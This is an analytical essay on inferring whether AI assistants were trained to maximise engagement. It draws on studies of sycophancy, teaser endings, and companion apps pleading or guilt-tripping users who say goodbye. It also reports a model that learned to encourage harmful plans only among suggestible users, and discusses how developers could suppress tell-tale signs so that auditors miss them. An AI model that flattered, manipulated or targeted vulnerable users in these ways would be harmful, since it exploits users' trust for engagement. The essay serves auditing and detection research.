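After seeing the behaviour, an observer multiplies their earlier odds that the assistant had engagement training by this ratio. In an invented example, the observer starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose 90% of assistants with engagement training end most answers with an offer to continue, but so do 85% of the rest. The ratio is 90/85, or about 1.06, so seeing the offers raises the chance only to 21%. Now suppose 10% of assistants with engagement training plead with users who say goodbye, compared with 1% of the rest. The ratio is 10, so seeing the pleading raises the chance to 71%. Not seeing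 it lowers the chance only slightly, to about 18.5%.

The formula doesn't measure how harmful a behaviour is. If assistants endorse bad medical decisions equally often with and without engagement training, the ratio is 1, so the behaviour is dangerous but isn't evidence of engagement training either way. The extra farewells from Meta's heart-trained model did little harm, but they were a fairly good clue to its reward.

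The denominator covers every other way of building an assistant, weighted by how common each one is. The ratio can therefore fall even if the effects of engagement training don't change. If one company's assistant learns a habit from engagement data and ten other companies train their models on its answers, the habit soon becomes weak evidence of engagement training in any of the eleven assistants.

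### Flattery and agreement

Flattery led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update, but it is probably the least informative behaviour on the list, and it is hard to measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the usual tests and found that they can't reliably separate the factors that shape a model's behaviour. In one common test, researchers ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and count how often the model backs down, but a model that is merely inconsistent would back down too. In another, they give the model a description of the user and check whether its answers change, but the change may reflect ordinary personalisation rather than flattery.

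A better test has to allow for users often being right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. Its test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user and designed to draw the model's agreement. Labels record whether the user's claim is false, disputed or impossible to check. A grading model then decides whether the answer failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

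The same team looked for the causes of sycophancy, starting with human raters. The team graded three public collections of people's choices between answers, comparing how often people chose the more agreeable answer with how often they chose the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
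| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, because the overall preference for agreement is small and is often largest where agreement is deserved. The last column shows that the preference depends heavily on who does the rating. Visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreement with false moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back.

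A small preference can still produce a very flattering assistant if training optimizes for it strongly enough. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the Chatbot Arena contests, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36 under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time. Training with this reward difference would raise the rate to 26% at $\beta=1$ and to 90% at $\beta=0.1$. This calculation is rough, because the 59% includes cases where the user was right and real rewards include checks on accuracy.

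How much a model flatters users also depends on how it behaved before training. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, light training changes the rate of agreement in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rate before training. For the same reward gap, a model that agrees half the time will shift about thirteen times as far as one that agrees 2% of the time. Two companies could therefore use the same reward and end up with very different amounts of flattery.

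AI judges could also make assistants too agreeable. Companies increasingly have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria, and a criterion such as empathy can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values likely to have this effect, then trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising a value had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to suppressing it. Values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The effect was modest and was measured in only one model, but the training needed no data from users.

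The largest effect in their study came from putting a profile of the user directly before the question, which involved no training and raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Someone who tests an assistant from an account with a long history is therefore partly measuring the effect of that history.

Flattery has many possible causes, so it is unsurprising that experts consulted by Fortune (2025) after the ChatGPT episode saw it as a problem for the whole industry. A behaviour that most assistants share is weak evidence of how any one of them was trained.

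### Offers to continue, and the teasers of March 2026

Many assistants end an answer by offering to do something more. This can be useful if, for example, someone who asked for a packing list also wants one for their children. The habit could come from graders, a system prompt or an older model, so counting closing offers reveals little about engagement training. A better test would have graders judge whether each answer left anything useful to do, then compare how often assistants made offers in the two cases.

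A teaser is an offer that withholds something to make the user curious. ChatGPT became known for teasers in March 2026. On 3 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised smoother conversations with fewer unnecessary dead ends, and said the update directly reflected user feedback. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reports that four days later, users on Reddit were comparing examples. One answer about the wolf cut, a hairstyle, had ended by mentioning one very specific mistake that stylists make, without saying what it was.

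elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* collected more complaints. One user had edited and resent the same message to find out what ChatGPT's "one trick" was, and got a different trick each time. Another noticed that in long conversations the hooks ended up promising things that the two had already discussed. A third had asked ChatGPT to stop, only for it to apologise profusely and do it again. The Spanish newspaper elDiario.es asked OpenAI about the behaviour and got no reply.

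The teasers also appeared with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model for harder questions, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?*. After a complete answer about heart-valve surgery, ChatGPT offered to name celebrities who had had the operation, adding that there were quite a few. Telling ChatGPT in the custom instructions to end its answers cleanly made the suggestions less frequent but didn't stop them.

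On 16 March, thirteen days after the release, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant again. Its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describe the change as reducing "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, which replaced the model on 5 May, asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

If the trick changes each time, the model has probably learned the form of a teaser and fills in the content later, rather than holding back a fact it has already worked out. Hooks that promise material the model has already given are hard to explain as helpfulness, since they offer nothing new. Because the hooks started suddenly, a change in post-training or the system prompt is more likely than a slow cause, such as the gradual spread of clickbait through web text.

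None of these clues shows what the model was rewarded for. A general habit of ending with a hook would explain them all, and that habit could have come from users who preferred lively endings in side-by-side comparisons, or from graders who were told to avoid dead ends (though OpenAI may have meant needless refusals by that phrase). It could also have come from a line in the system prompt. In January, OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it called a system prompt update, and it didn't explain in the March release notes how it removed the teasers. The partial success of custom instructions is consistent with either a trained habit or a conflicting system prompt.

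elDiarioAR reports that many users suspected advertising was the motive. OpenAI had begun testing adverts in the United States on 9 February, and longer conversations leave more room for them. This gave OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, but it doesn't show what OpenAI rewarded. The quick fix doesn't rule out a role for engagement data either, since a company can remove an embarrassing phrase and keep the reward that favoured it.

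Even so, a teaser is stronger evidence of engagement training than a plain offer if it withholds part of the answer. A grader who sees a recipe with its last step missing should mark it down, so ordinary training on quality ought to discourage that kind of teaser. Graders have little reason to penalise a teaser added to a complete answer, so it could survive almost any training. The useful measure is therefore how often the assistant's first answer omits something the user asked for, which it then supplies on request.

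### Goodbyes

When a user says goodbye, there is usually nothing left to help with, so any effort to keep the conversation going needs another explanation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how five popular companion apps replied to goodbyes. Nearly 40% of the replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic. Some made the user feel guilty, with lines like "I exist solely for you." Others described physically holding on to the user, or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. Karpas interviewed De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, about the results in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026).

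People who encountered the tactics sent more messages and wrote more words after saying goodbye than they otherwise would have. Guilt and coercion had less effect than the fear of missing out. Karpas attributes this to people noticing heavy-handed pressure and resisting it.

De Freitas and colleagues found manipulation in 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on a sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to support users' well-being, so the behaviour evidently doesn't follow automatically from building a companion app.

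Of the five apps, Chai had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes, even though it is the one whose company has published experiments in choosing replies to keep users talking. That is the opposite of what you would expect if clingy goodbyes were a simple sign of engagement training. However, Chai may have changed its methods since those experiments, and the study didn't examine how any of the apps trained its models.

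Fiction and persona instructions are the obvious other explanations when a model pleads with users not to leave. Novels and films contain many lovers who beg each other not to go, and a model playing a jealous partner will draw on those scenes even if its training included no data from users. Developers can also write the same behaviour into a persona's instructions, as xAI did for the companion Ani. Companion apps are therefore a poor place to look for signs that a model was rewarded for engagement. Pleading from a general assistant with no persona would be much stronger evidence.

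Some pressure on users to stay comes from the app's design rather than the model. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were, or might be, addicted to chatbots. The researchers found that when people try to delete their Character.AI accounts, a pop-up warns that they will lose "the love we shared". The message is automatic, so it is good evidence of what the company wanted but no evidence of how it trained its model.

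In autumn 2026, people on TikTok began telling ChatGPT, a general assistant, that they were about to delete the app, and posting its replies. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) reports that one repost passed 14 million views. ChatGPT's farewells used dates, events and shared habits that it remembered. One farewell listed, among other things, roughly 900 uses of the word "CHAT" in the user's history.

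These replies look like an appeal to stay, and the creator who popularized the trend captioned her video "How could I ever delete this app????" But the user was joking, which invites ChatGPT to play along. People also post only the most touching replies, so the videos can't show how often ChatGPT responds this way. To measure that, someone would have to send the same message from many accounts and record every reply.

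### Memories, friendship and feelings

The fake goodbyes depend on memory, which ChatGPT also uses for ordinary reasons. OpenAI says its May 2026 memory upgrades save people from repeating themselves. An assistant that remembers a nut allergy when suggesting a recipe is doing its job, so counting references to past chats would provide little evidence of engagement training. A better measure is how often the assistant brings up personal details irrelevant to the request, and whether it does so more when the user is leaving. If it does, training on user approval could still explain the pattern, since users may well enjoy a sentimental goodbye.

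Two benchmarks from 2025 measure claims of friendship. In one, *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had other language models check the answers for six kinds of manipulative design. They define one kind, "user retention", as an attempt to foster a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that are untruthful about what a chatbot is. Llama 3 70B did this in 97% of the relevant conversations, the highest rate of the 14 models.

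Despite the category's name, Kran and colleagues measured friendliness in single answers. They did not test whether it made users stay longer, or what each model had been rewarded for. They also wrote the prompts to elicit the behaviour, so a chatbot that warmly agrees to be a lonely person's friend may simply be doing what it was asked.

Pistilli, Kaffee and Jernite designed *INTIMA* around people who treat chatbots as companions. It has 368 prompts based on 31 kinds of user behaviour, and sorts answers into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain a boundary and those that do neither. Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 all reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Phi-4 was trained largely on text written by other models, so it could have picked up its warmth by imitation. Because all four models show the same tendency and come from different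 companies, an observer can't use it to pick out one that was trained on engagement.

User settings also affect an assistant's claims of friendship or feeling. Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to turn its warmth and enthusiasm up or down from a menu. An affectionate reply in a screenshot may therefore reflect little more than the settings the account holder chose.

### Different treatment of lonely or suggestible users

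One model trained on simulated thumbs-up clicks learned to encourage harmful plans only among the few users who would reward it for doing so. A similar pattern in a deployed assistant would be stronger evidence of engagement training than general flattery, because it is hard to see why anyone would ask for an assistant that behaves this way. The natural way to test for it is to send the same request many times, changing only the cues about the user, such as a mention of living alone or of trusting the assistant's judgement completely.

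Any good assistant should treat some users differently. It might be gentler with someone recently bereaved, and safety rules may require it to suggest outside help to a person in distress. A difference needs explaining when it works against the vulnerable user, for example if the assistant approves a risky investment for a trusting person but warns a sceptical one against it.

Even this has other possible explanations. The examples in preference data vary by type of user as well as topic, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for answers that validated the user in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A reward model fitted to such data could learn to score agreement higher for these users, even if the data didn't record whether anyone came back.

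In the SycoDrift tests, inappropriate agreement rose after a conversation that revealed a user's personality, even when the conversation came from a different person. It fell slightly after a long, impersonal analytical text. A test of how assistants treat lonely users therefore needs a comparison group whose messages are equally personal but show no loneliness. Otherwise, it may only measure the effect of users talking about themselves.

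Targeting vulnerable users would also not show whether the company trained on approval or engagement, because either signal can favour targeting if those users react differently from everyone else. The kind of special treatment might help distinguish the two. Extra praise for suggestible users fits approval, while giving lonely users more reasons to stay, or suggesting less often that they call a friend, would fit engagement better.

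### What users think causes sycophancy

People who use these products every day have their own theories. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, all from the second half of 2025. They read a selection closely and used keyword counts to estimate how common each theme was.

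Many users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged and attract subscribers, and one compared this to social media design. Some thought the offers at the end of its replies served the same purpose. Others blamed training on human ratings, though by the keyword estimate this came up in only about 0.05% of the discussion. Some thought ChatGPT was copying a society that prefers validation to facts, or reflecting users' own messages back at them.

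One user pointed to what they said was an old system prompt for GPT-4o, which told the model to match the user's "vibe". If the text was genuine, it supports the idea that the behaviour was deliberate, but the prompt could have caused it without any training on engagement. The users' theories often treat deliberate behaviour and training on engagement as the same thing.

The same people devised inventive tests for flattery. They proposed weak business ideas on purpose, asked about their own work while pretending to be someone else, and gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini for comparison. These are sensible tests of behaviour, and a difference between companies' assistants at least rules out causes that all the companies share.

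Users' memories are a less reliable guide to how a model has changed. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May were overly agreeable. OpenAI reported nearly the reverse, saying it withdrew its most notorious flattering update at the end of April. Anyone comparing versions needs saved transcripts.

### Contrasts that separate the causes

Comparing how often an assistant tries to continue a conversation in different situations narrows down the possible causes more than a single rate does. The table shows the pattern each cause would probably produce.

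| Cause | A useful step remains | Nothing useful remains | The user says goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| A fixed habit, from a system prompt or imitation | Often | Often | Often |
| Approval, as with Meta's hearts | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely, with a warm farewell |
| A clingy persona or fiction | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, as pleading |
| A reward for another message | Often | Often | More often still |

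If an assistant offers more help when nothing useful remains to be done, that is evidence against helpfulness as the explanation, but it fits a fixed habit as well as it fits engagement training. To tell those two apart, an observer has to check whether the offers become more insistent when the user says goodbye. Training that rewards another message could have that effect, but there is no reason to expect it from a fixed habit.

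Suppose that a hook raises the chance of another message only from 80% to 85% mid-conversation, because most people would have written again anyway, but from 5% to 25% after a goodbye. If the reference model uses a hook 10% of the time in both places and $\beta=0.1$, training on the chance of another message raises the rate of hooks to about 15% mid-conversation and 45% after a goodbye. The figures are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever a hook makes the most difference to people who are about to leave.

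Unlike flattery, the way an assistant handles goodbyes can also distinguish training on engagement from training on approval. Meta's model trained on heart reactions learned to bring conversations to a close, whereas a model rewarded for keeping users talking should learn to prolong them.

The goodbye test is much better at detecting rewards for longer conversations than rewards for return visits. If pleading with users to stay annoys them enough that they don't come back the next day, training on retention will discourage it, and the assistant may instead say a pleasant goodbye that mentions tomorrow. A friendly assistant with no such training might do the same.

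Pressure to stay when a user says goodbye could also come from imitating fiction or playing a persona, and the type of pressure can help distinguish these explanations from engagement training. Melodrama is full of guilt and clinging, so an assistant that mostly pleads looks like one playing a part. Guilt and coercion prolonged conversations less than the fear of missing out did, so a model that had learned from users' behaviour should drift towards small, effective hooks, such as mentioning an interesting fact whenever someone is about to leave.

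Other comparisons remove one possible cause at a time. Since August 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to run temporary chats with or without their memories and custom instructions, so they can test the same goodbye both ways. If the behaviour disappears when developers call the model directly, without the app's system prompt, the prompt probably caused it. Comparing successive versions from one company also helps, because a behaviour that appears overnight must come from something that changed that day.

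### Which behaviours could tell an observer most

The ranking below is a judgement, because nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for any of these behaviours. Measuring it would require a large set of assistants whose training rewards were known. The ranking assumes a general-purpose assistant with no persona, tested from an account with no history unless the test is about memory.

| Rank | Behaviour | Result that would point towards engagement | Most serious rival |
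|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resistance to goodbyes | Hooks become more common as the user signals leaving | Fiction in the pretraining data |
| 2 | Treatment of lonely or suggestible users | They get more reasons to stay, for the same request | Approval signals |
| 3 | Teasers | The first answer omits something the user asked for | Imitation of clickbait or of another model |
| 4 | Reminders of past chats | Irrelevant memories cluster around goodbyes | Approval of sentimental farewells |
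| 5 | Closing offers | Offers continue when nothing useful remains | A habit from a system prompt or an older model |
| 6 | Claims of friendship or feeling | Claims increase when the user mentions other company | Users who ask for friendship |
| 7 | Flattery and agreement | Hardly any result would | Human raters' tastes |

The second and third places could easily be swapped. Targeted treatment would be very hard to explain without some signal from users, but it is hard to find, and training on user approval would explain it nearly as well as training on engagement. Teasers that damage an answer are easier to find and go against what graders want, but they could spread to other assistants from one widely copied model.

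An observer who finds several of these behaviours together shouldn't multiply their ratios as if the behaviours were independent. Flattery, warmth and claims of friendship may all come from a single preference among raters, in which case finding all three is little better evidence than finding one. Resistance to goodbyes combined with damaged answers would be stronger evidence, because it is hard to name an ordinary cause of both. The tests described here didn't cover that combination in a general assistant. The farewell study was of companion apps, *DarkBench* and *INTIMA* didn't compare goodbyes with the rest of a conversation, and the complaints about ChatGPT's teasers came from people who noticed them and were annoyed enough to post.

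## Whether a reward can be inferred from behaviour

One way to guess at a model's reward is to count suspicious behaviours. A more ambitious way is to calculate it by reversing the formula that links a reward to a trained model.

### Running the formula backwards

Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms of the exact solution for training with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and rearrange it to get the reward:

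$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

If training made an answer much more common, the answer must have had a high reward. Direct preference optimisation relies on this relationship, which lets the assistant serve as its own reward model.

In the toy example, training at $\beta=0.5$ raised the share of answers with closing questions from 20% to 65% and lowered the share of plain answers from 80% to 35%. The logarithm of the new share divided by the old is 1.18 for closing questions and −0.83 for plain answers. Multiplying the difference between these logarithms, 2.01, by $\beta$ recovers the reward difference of 1 assumed in the example.

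The last term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same trained model if they differ only by an amount that is fixed for each prompt. Suppose a heavy user has a 90% chance of returning tomorrow and an occasional user a 20% chance, whatever the assistant tells them. That difference has no effect on training, so nobody can recover it from the trained model. Only an answer's effect on a user's chance of returning can influence the trained model.

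### What an outsider lacks

An outsider rarely knows $\beta$. Without it, they can calculate only the reward divided by $\beta$, so a strong reward with a heavy penalty looks the same as a weak reward with a light one. They can still rank the answers by reward.

Not having the reference model is a bigger problem. Suppose an outsider finds that an assistant ends 65% of its answers with a question, and knows that $\beta$ was 0.5. If the reference model ended 20% of its answers that way, the reward favoured closing questions by 1. If the figure was 65%, the reward was neutral, and if it was 90%, the reward penalised them by about 0.8. Companies that sell access to an assistant generally keep its earlier stages private, though developers who let anyone download their models often publish the pretrained version too.

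The outsider may not have the model's probabilities either. They can still estimate the share of answers that show a habit, such as ending in a question, by sampling. A thousand answers to one prompt would give that share to within about 3 percentage points. But sampling can't measure the probability of one particular 200-word answer, which may never appear twice.

Very improbable tokens can distort an inferred reward even when the probabilities are exact. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference between two models' log-probabilities as a reward and finds this problem. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets a log-ratio of 6.9, far higher than the closing questions got, although users would almost never see it. The paper therefore weights each token by its probability.

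The two models in that comparison were the base versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Training on the recovered reward would turn one company's model into the other's, but nobody trained either model that way. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a more general result that, under certain assumptions, a reward can be derived from any model that has learned to predict text, even one that has had no reinforcement learning.

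Inferring a positive reward for closing offers is therefore weak evidence that anyone rewarded them. The inferred reward would also be positive if the model had picked up the habit by imitating an older one. In Meta's experiment, emoji use more than doubled during training even though the reward model couldn't detect emoji, so the same method would infer a positive reward for them too.

### Attempts to recover rewards

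Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards would make an observed behaviour optimal. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so researchers need an extra rule to choose among them. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt to apply such methods to language models.

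In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) calculated a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single best guess. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of short texts, one written by the model before training and one after. The distribution narrowed over five rounds of data.

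As a check, they retrained the original model with the recovered reward. Training on the reward recovered after one round of data produced broken, evasive text, but rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward had. Helpfulness was harder to recover. The recovered reward identified the better answer in a pair only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and using a larger model barely improved this.

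Narrowing is encouraging, but it happens within a family of rewards that the researchers chose in advance, each a weighted sum of features of the text. A distribution like this usually narrows as data arrive, even if the true reward is outside the family. Every candidate is also a function of the text alone, so none includes information about who or what produced the scores.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the log-ratio in the inversion formula from the models' answers, without using probabilities. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the model before training, and train a scoring model to pick out the trained model's answer. The best possible scoring model gives scores equal to the log-ratio plus an amount that depends only on the prompt.

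They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, which they had trained with five known reward models in turn. The recovered rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards, where 1 means that both put all the answers in the same order. They also broke the recovered rewards down into features. For a reward biased towards length, these included restating the same point, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. However, finding the features behind a fault required roughly 100 to 500 known examples of it, so the method works best for an auditor who already knows what to look for.

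Both teams needed answers the model gave before training, and in both cases a single known reward explained the change. A commercial assistant may go through several rounds of training, each with its own rewards, as well as fine-tuning on example answers. An auditor who compared the first model with the last would see only the combined effect of all this training.

### The same reward from a different source

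An auditor who overcame these problems and recovered the reward exactly would know which answers it favoured, but not where the scores came from.

A hypothetical company trains a reward model on its logs to predict whether a user will return within a week. For one prompt, the model predicts a 40% chance of return after a plain answer and 46% after the same answer with an offer of further help. A second company has never looked at return visits. Its paid raters find such offers considerate, and they score the plain answer 0.80 and the answer with the offer 0.86.

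The raters' scores are 0.40 higher for both answers, so this difference cancels out. At each company, the offer adds 0.06 to the score. If the scores match in this way on every prompt, and both companies use the same reference model and the same $\beta$, the exact solution is the same assistant for both. An outsider could not tell from its answers which company had made it, however many prompts they sent.

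Beigi and colleagues came close to demonstrating this. One of their known reward models had learned from crowdworkers' choices between answers. After an assistant was trained with that model, the researchers inferred a reward from the assistant's text, using a program that was given only models' answers. They then used the inferred reward to train a second assistant from the same starting point. When GPT-4 compared the two assistants' answers, it preferred the second one's 48.5% of the time, close to the 50% that would mean neither had an advantage.

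*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same, so that even an observer with unlimited data could not detect them from behaviour. Its theorems concern idealised agents in small, fully specified environments, but some apply naturally to engagement.

If a reward depends on what happens after an action, only its average for that action affects behaviour. A reward of 1 when the user returns and 0 when they don't should therefore produce the same behaviour as an immediate reward of 0.46 for any answer after which 46% of users return. In this idealised setting, actual return visits, accurate predictions of them, and raters' scores that happen to equal those predictions are interchangeable as rewards.

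The timing of the reward can also be impossible to recover. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score for the state $s$ that a conversation has reached. A developer can add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, without changing which behaviour is best. Whatever the model gains by entering a state, it pays back with interest on leaving. A company could therefore pay a retention reward in full when the user returns, or in instalments as each message changes the chance of a return, and aim at the same behaviour either way.

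*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is even more pessimistic about inferring people's goals from their behaviour. It treats behaviour as the result of a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. Someone who always orders fish may love fish and be good at getting what they want, or hate fish and be perfectly bad at it. The paper argues that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. The observer has to make an assumption about the planner that the behaviour can't justify.

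This problem is less serious for language models than for people. The planner is the training algorithm, which engineers designed to raise the reward, so an auditor can safely rule out that it was lowering the reward. But two companies could still have the same reward from different sources, and knowing everything about the algorithm wouldn't let an auditor tell them apart.

### The argument that outsiders cannot tell

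These results suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Rewards from different sources can produce assistants that behave the same.
2. Outsiders see only behaviour.
3. Developers can train away any visible signs of where the reward came from.

If all three hold, no outsider can establish whether a company trained its assistant on engagement. Each is open to a serious objection.

The example of the two companies supports the premise about identical behaviour, but it required their scores to match on every prompt, and real sources of reward rarely match so closely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the crowdworkers behind one collection of preference data and the public voters behind another had a similar overall preference for agreeable answers. But when users' claims had higher stakes, the crowdworkers' preference fell from 12.5 percentage points to 2.9, while the voters' rose from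 7.8 to 16.3. Assistants trained on the two collections might flatter users about equally on average but very differently when the stakes are high.

People's reactions also have quirks that a trained model can pick up. Meta's assistant learned its farewells from users' heart reactions, and a grader scoring answers one at a time would have had little reason to favour them. This is a strong objection, because it makes exact matches unlikely in practice, even if they are possible in theory. But an outsider can use a quirk to identify the source of the feedback only if they know which source produces it, and few people would have predicted the farewells. Some quirks also don't come from the feedback. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed in how they scored words about agency and words about connection to others, and that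 the pretrained models already differed in the same way.

Outsiders can learn more about an assistant's reward by choosing what to test than by only watching its behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem with people, in which an observer tries to tell a user with a biased view of results from an unbiased user who faces different odds. If the bias is simple and fixed, the observer can't tell them apart by watching their choices, however long they watch. If it is confirmation bias, the observer can tell them apart by arranging a run of failures, because the unbiased user gives up on the failing option while the biased one sticks with it. This method doesn't work for every fixed bias.

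By analogy, a tester should look for prompts on which an assistant trained on return visits and one trained on raters' scores would behave differently. This helps only if the two rewards differ somewhere, because assistants trained on identical rewards will respond to every test the same way.

An observer would learn more about the reward from changing the training than from changing the prompts. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, for a related kind of training, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by comparing behaviour trained on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. For an assistant, this would mean training it more than once, which only the developer can do. The developer could also retrain it on logs from users with different habits, which would change the scores based on return visits but not the raters' scores.

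Outsiders can get part of this benefit by comparing successive versions of an assistant. The earlier version, if it is still available, can stand in for the missing reference model, and the effects of anything both versions share, such as pretraining data, largely cancel out. But the comparison still reflects everything the company changed between the two versions. OpenAI's April 2025 update made several changes at once, so a reward inferred from the versions before and after it would have mixed their effects.

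Someone with just a chat window can observe only the assistant's behaviour, but outsiders in general also have other sources, such as the employees who told reporters about HH.

There is good evidence that developers can remove visible signs. Meta stripped repeated phrases from its training data, and OpenAI cut down ChatGPT's teasers within two weeks. But a developer can remove only the signs it knows about, and training may produce others as long as the reward stays the same.

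Suppose a reference model gives plain answers 80% of the time, adds a teaser 10% of the time and adds a personal question the other 10%. The teaser and the personal question each add 1 to the reward. Training at $\beta=0.5$ raises each of them to about 32%. If the developer then bans teasers, personal questions rise to 48%. A tester who counted only teasers would conclude that the problem was solved, even though nearly half of all answers would still contain something to keep the user talking.

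The argument proves that no behavioural test can settle every possible case, but such tests may still be useful in the cases outsiders are likely to meet.

### What a test result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 assistants had engagement training, so one picked at random has a 30% chance of having had it. A test for some sign of this training is positive for 240 of those 300 assistants (80%) and for 350 of the other 700 (50%). Of the 590 assistants that test positive, 240 had engagement training, so a positive result raises the chance to 41%. Of the 410 that test negative, 60 had it, so a negative result lowers the chance to 15%.

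If developers suppress the sign until engagement-trained assistants and others both show it 50% of the time, testing for it doesn't change the estimated chance that an assistant was trained on engagement. Suppressing it further can backfire. If only 20% of engagement-trained assistants show the sign while 50% of the others do, its absence suggests engagement training, at least to a tester who knows about the suppression.

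| Positive with engagement training | Positive without it | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 15% | 41% |
| 88% | 2% | 95% | 5% |

The last row shows that a single test could make an observer 95% sure an assistant had engagement training only if almost no assistants without that training showed the sign.

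Repeating a weak test on the same assistant doesn't make the test stronger. A thousand more prompts would show more precisely whether this assistant has the habit, but half of the assistants without engagement training have it too. Using different tests helps more. Five independent tests as good as the one in the first row, all positive, would raise the chance that the assistant had engagement training from 30% to 82%. If all five measured the same underlying warmth, however, the chance would stay near 41%.

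### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives one detailed account of tracing a strange behaviour back to a reward. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

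With GPT-5.4, both OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase in mentions of the creatures. This time, staff found that the mentions were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Those answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per answer about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt called for playful language, which partly explained the mentions. But they had also grown more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

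Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score the outputs containing either word higher.

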